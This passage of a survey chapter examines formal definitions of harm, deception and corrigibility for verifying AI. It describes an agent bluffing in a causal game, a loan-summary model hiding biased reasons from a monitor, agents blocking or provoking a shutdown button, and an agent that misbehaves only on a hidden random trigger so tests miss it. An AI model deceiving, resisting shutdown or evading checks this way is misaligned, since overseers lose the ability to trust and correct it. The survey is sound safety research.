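Even with a perfect world model, the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal would need a definition of harm. Several researchers have tried to define harm mathematically, and others have tried to define deception and corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. Such a definition may be unusable in a specification because people disagree about it, because it refers to facts that nobody can observe, or because checking it takes too much computation.

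### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Under both treatments 80 percent survive, so an AI that considers only survival has no reason to prefer either. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

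The definition compares what happened with what would have happened under some default action, such as giving no treatment. If action *a* led to outcome *y*, then, slightly simplified,

> harm = Σ P(the default would have led to *y*′, given that *a* led to *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y*′) − *U*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *y*′ and *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The maximum ensures that only outcomes better than the actual one count. If *U* is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm of a treatment is the chance that a patient dies with it but would have lived without it.

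| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

An AI can take harm into account by maximizing its utility *U* minus λ times the harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. Richens and colleagues tested this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and gave up only 2 percent of the benefit. They also proved that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on actual outcomes can replace the comparison with what would otherwise have happened. For any such objective, some change in the environment makes the AI choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining.

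Nobody can observe the last row of the table, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The figure of 10 percent assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and patients who would not. The harm would be zero if it killed only patients who were going to die anyway, and 20 percent if it killed only those who were going to recover. A clinical trial would show 80 percent survival in each case. A proof that an AI keeps harm below some limit therefore depends on a causal model that trial data alone cannot confirm.

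### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose a patient gets no treatment and dies. If the person who did nothing was a passing stranger, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero. If it was a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1, and the harm is 0.6, because that treatment would have saved 60 percent of such patients. The harm differs even though the outcome and the medical facts are the same. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and leave the choice to whoever asks the question.

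Pre-emption causes a different problem. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the formula gives a harm of zero, although Alice plainly harmed him. Richens and colleagues solve this by letting the modeler ignore some causal paths. If the modeler holds Eve's actual behavior fixed, she steals nothing in the comparison, so Bob keeps his clubs and Alice's theft counts as harm.

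But the modeler can't always do this. In one of their examples, Alice steals one dollar from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. The equations are the same in both cases except for the labels, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery, while some philosophers deny that she did in the shooting. No formula based only on the equations and utilities can produce both judgments.

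Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a free choice of paths lets the modeler tailor the result. They use a standard definition of causation instead. An event harms a person if

1. the person ends up below a default level of well-being, and
2. the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, one may hold any other variables at their actual values. Holding Eve's inaction fixed makes Alice's theft a cause of Bob's loss, so nobody has to select a path. Someone still has to choose the default level. For example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

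Freely holding variables fixed can also give the wrong verdict. Richens and colleagues describe two snipers watching a soldier who is drowning in a river. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier. If the first sniper's inaction is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though nobody could have saved him.

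The list of available actions also matters. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into a fence and injures him slightly. They call harm "strict" if the alternative would not have been worse. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob claims he would have avoided both obstacles had the car alerted him. If the model includes an alert and Bob is right about his driving, the harm was strict. A manufacturer could therefore prove that its car never causes strict harm by leaving an option out of the model.

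Researchers are still proposing other baselines. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with an alternative that does worse on average, and counts the people for whom the alternative would have been better. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments in pairs can produce a circular ranking. In their tuberculosis example, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. They recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which avoids the circularity but no longer distinguishes the two treatments in the table. Comparing every treatment with one fixed default would also avoid the circularity, since each treatment would get a single number, but people would have to agree on the default.

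Computational difficulty is a lesser obstacle. Deciding whether an event caused harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition is intractable in general, partly because there are so many sets of variables to hold fixed (over a billion in a model with 30 variables). Beckers and colleagues expect realistic models of harm to be small enough to check case by case. That may be true of a model of a car and a fence, but an agent that gives advice to strangers would need a much larger one.

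### Deception in a causal game

The most developed formal definition of deception comes from Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues (2023). They work with causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs in which arrows show what influences what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. Agent *S* deceives agent *T* about a statement φ if

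1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. *S* does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, meaning it would be willing to act differently if the outcome were guaranteed.

In their example, *S* is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It can defend or retreat. *T* sees *S*'s move but not its strength, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. *S* gets 2 points if *T* does not attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. *S* is usually strong when it defends, so *T* attacks only if *S* retreats. A weak *S* therefore gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends.

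This bluff meets all three conditions. *T* acts as if *S* were strong and would attack if it knew that *S* was weak. If *T* were certain not to attack, a weak *S* would retreat and get 3 points, so it defends to prevent the attack. Finally, *S* does not believe that it is strong. This last condition is weaker than it looks, because *S* defends whatever its strength and so, by the definition, doesn't believe that it is weak either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a deceiver must privately keep an accurate representation of the truth.

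Other researchers define deception without requiring the AI to have beliefs or intentions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also defines deception by its effects on the person deceived. These definitions are easier to test, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that they don't establish whether a model chose its words because they would mislead. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 7 of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

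Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks their definition by going through every possible setting of the game. The bluffing game has only two settings, but twenty yes-or-no facts would give about a million, and they concede that the check may become intractable for realistic problems. They used the check during training to accept only policies that do not deceive. They also tried a simpler method, which trains *S* as though its move had no effect on *T*. This prevented the bluff, but *S* learned nothing in a second game where it can earn points only by informing *T*. An assistant trained to ignore its effect on its user would have the same trouble learning to inform the user.

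### What probes can measure

The missing pieces for a language model are its beliefs and intentions, which interpretability research tries to find inside the network. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to estimate, for example, whether the model is lying.

Testing a deception probe requires examples in which the model is known to have lied. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gets these by asking a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keeping the question only if the model gives the same answer every time. It then adds a hint that pushes the model toward another answer. If the model switches, the paper counts the new answer as deceptive, even though nothing in the transcript reveals the deception. It reports that probes can detect such cases.

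This is a sensible way to measure belief about simple facts, but the hint may have changed what the model believes, in which case its new answer is honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that prompts can appear to have this effect. It also describes a model trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalized mentioning nationality, so the model learned to describe those applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of wording without any plan, and the summaries would look the same in both cases. Smith and colleagues think there may be no fact of the matter about whether current models have such intentions.

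A probe can also learn to detect something other than deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined probes trained to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones. They did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its truthful answers. They still separated the two kinds of instruction when the response stated nothing true or false, so a high score may only show that the probe recognizes the instruction.

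*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use tools. With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent per harmless turn, a probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs in which the agent had falsified something. At 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. If false alarms are independent, a 2 percent rate would flag about a third of honest runs with 20 turns. Google's Gemini produced the runs, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the recorded text. The result is therefore useful for auditing records but reveals little about what Gemini believed.

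Better probes could provide good evidence about a model's beliefs, at least for simple facts. Intention is harder to establish because it depends on what the model would have done if its goal had already been met. Researchers can investigate this by varying the prompt, but they can't test every situation, so they get experimental evidence rather than a proof.

### Why a shutdown button is hard to specify

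Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the acceptance of correction to a small problem about a shutdown button. They consider an agent that maximizes a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and want one for which the agent

1. shuts down when people press the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it,
3. has no incentive to press it or cause them to press it,
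4. builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal task.

The obvious attempt is to reward the agent for doing the task if nobody presses the shutdown button and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 points and people press the button half the time. The agent can block the button, or it can misbehave so that people press it 90 percent of the time. Either action reduces the value of the task by 1 point. The table shows the agent's expected score.

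| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent blocks the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent frightens people into pressing it. Only a reward close to 10 avoids both problems, and it stops working as soon as the agent's prospects change.

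A method called utility indifference continually adjusts the reward so that, when people press the button, the agent gets whatever reward it would have expected had they not pressed it. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will shut down and will not give up any reward to change the chance of a press. But it judges every action by the reward it would get if nobody pressed the button. If it writes software for construction machines, it will therefore not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them obey the button, which violates condition 4.

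Another consequence is that the agent may arrange for the button to be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent calculates an expected score of 10. It therefore builds the arm, which violates condition 3.

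Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing deception and manipulation doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still has a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent constructing a building, since stopping all the machines at once could endanger people nearby.

Researchers also disagree on the conditions for corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) keeps the original list, and its construction meets every condition except the fourth, which an extension addresses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives shutdown absolute priority over the task, but acknowledges that such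 priorities are much harder to apply when instructions are vague.

### Nayebi's ranked goals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single score with five, each with its own weight. In order of importance, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In the simplest version, the agent makes one decision. It can wait for approval, act at once and disable the switch, or turn itself off. Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch alone, provided that the gaps between the weights are large enough and the task's value is bounded.

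For example, if the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the most important goal and anything else scores −1, so acting without approval loses 14 points. The agent could gain at most 8 points on truth, 3 on irreversible effects, 2 on the task and none on the switch, for a total of 13, so disobeying always lowers its overall score.

The theorem is sound, but its agent obeys because it is rewarded for obedience more than for anything else. Developers would still have to ensure that a trained model has these goals with these weights, and nobody can read a utility function out of a language model. The agent also asks permission before every action, but Nayebi shows that even a corrigible agent can do harm if its overseer approves everything. Truthfulness is well defined in the theorem only because the agent speaks a small formal language in which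 the state of the world and the agent's observations determine whether each sentence is true. For real models, Nayebi suggests tests of factual accuracy, which would miss many ways of misleading people in ordinary English.

A further theorem covers agents that take many steps, create other agents and have learned their goals imperfectly. It assumes that every new agent inherits the five goals, and limits the probability of a violation to

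> ε × *C* × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1)),

where ε measures the errors in learning and planning, *C* depends on the weights, and *T* is the number of steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, states how much the agent values a reward one step later.

Unless developers cap the rewards, Nayebi's proof requires γ to be below 1/9, not just below about 1/3. The proof needs the fourth weight to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, and that sum is more than four times the fourth weight. An agent with such a low γ hardly plans ahead. The sum in the formula also grows very fast with the number of steps. It is about 1.1 billion after ten steps with γ at 0.1, and would be about 340,000 after 100 steps even if capping the rewards allowed a γ of 0.9. The errors would have to be tiny for the theorem to guarantee anything about a long task.

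### Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that no such guarantee is possible. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) summarizes it as showing that any nontrivial property of what programs do is undecidable. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't, and undecidable if no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. The notes give the example of deciding whether a program adds one to its input. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

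The proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable in 1936. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Nayebi applies this to AI safety by constructing, for any program *P*, an agent that runs *P*, causes a catastrophe if *P* stops, and otherwise does nothing. A procedure that could determine whether any given agent will ever cause a catastrophe could then determine, for every *P*, whether *P* stops, which is impossible.

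*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also applies Rice's theorem to alignment. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) goes further and concludes that guarantees of "aligned" behavior "can never be total".

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that can decide how every possible program will behave, but it doesn't prevent proofs about a particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program which ignores its input and prints "hello" will never send an email. Engineers proved that the seL4 kernel matches its specification, even though no procedure can decide this for all kernels. They designed the kernel to be verifiable and could change code that was hard to verify. Any sound verifier will leave some programs undecided, but a developer only needs to write one program that passes. Dafny, for example, rejects some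 correct programs because it can't find a proof, and developers can rewrite them until it does.

Nayebi recognizes that restricting agents to a class that can be checked would avoid the problem, but doubts that people would accept the restriction. This doubt is reasonable for an entire language model, since training does not produce a network designed to be easy to prove things about. But developers already accept such restrictions for the code around the model, as Garby and colleagues did with the small language in their secrecy proof.

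A limit on the number of steps also removes the undecidability. If an agent can make at most 1,000 tool calls, each with finitely many possible results, a computer could in principle try every combination. But even with only ten possible results per call, there are 10^1000 combinations, which is too many to try in practice. Nayebi argues that a randomized check can settle such cases efficiently. However, an agent could pick a random 100-digit number at the start of each run and misbehave only if it matched a number hidden in its code. No feasible number of test runs would expose this, although an engineer who read the code might notice it at once.
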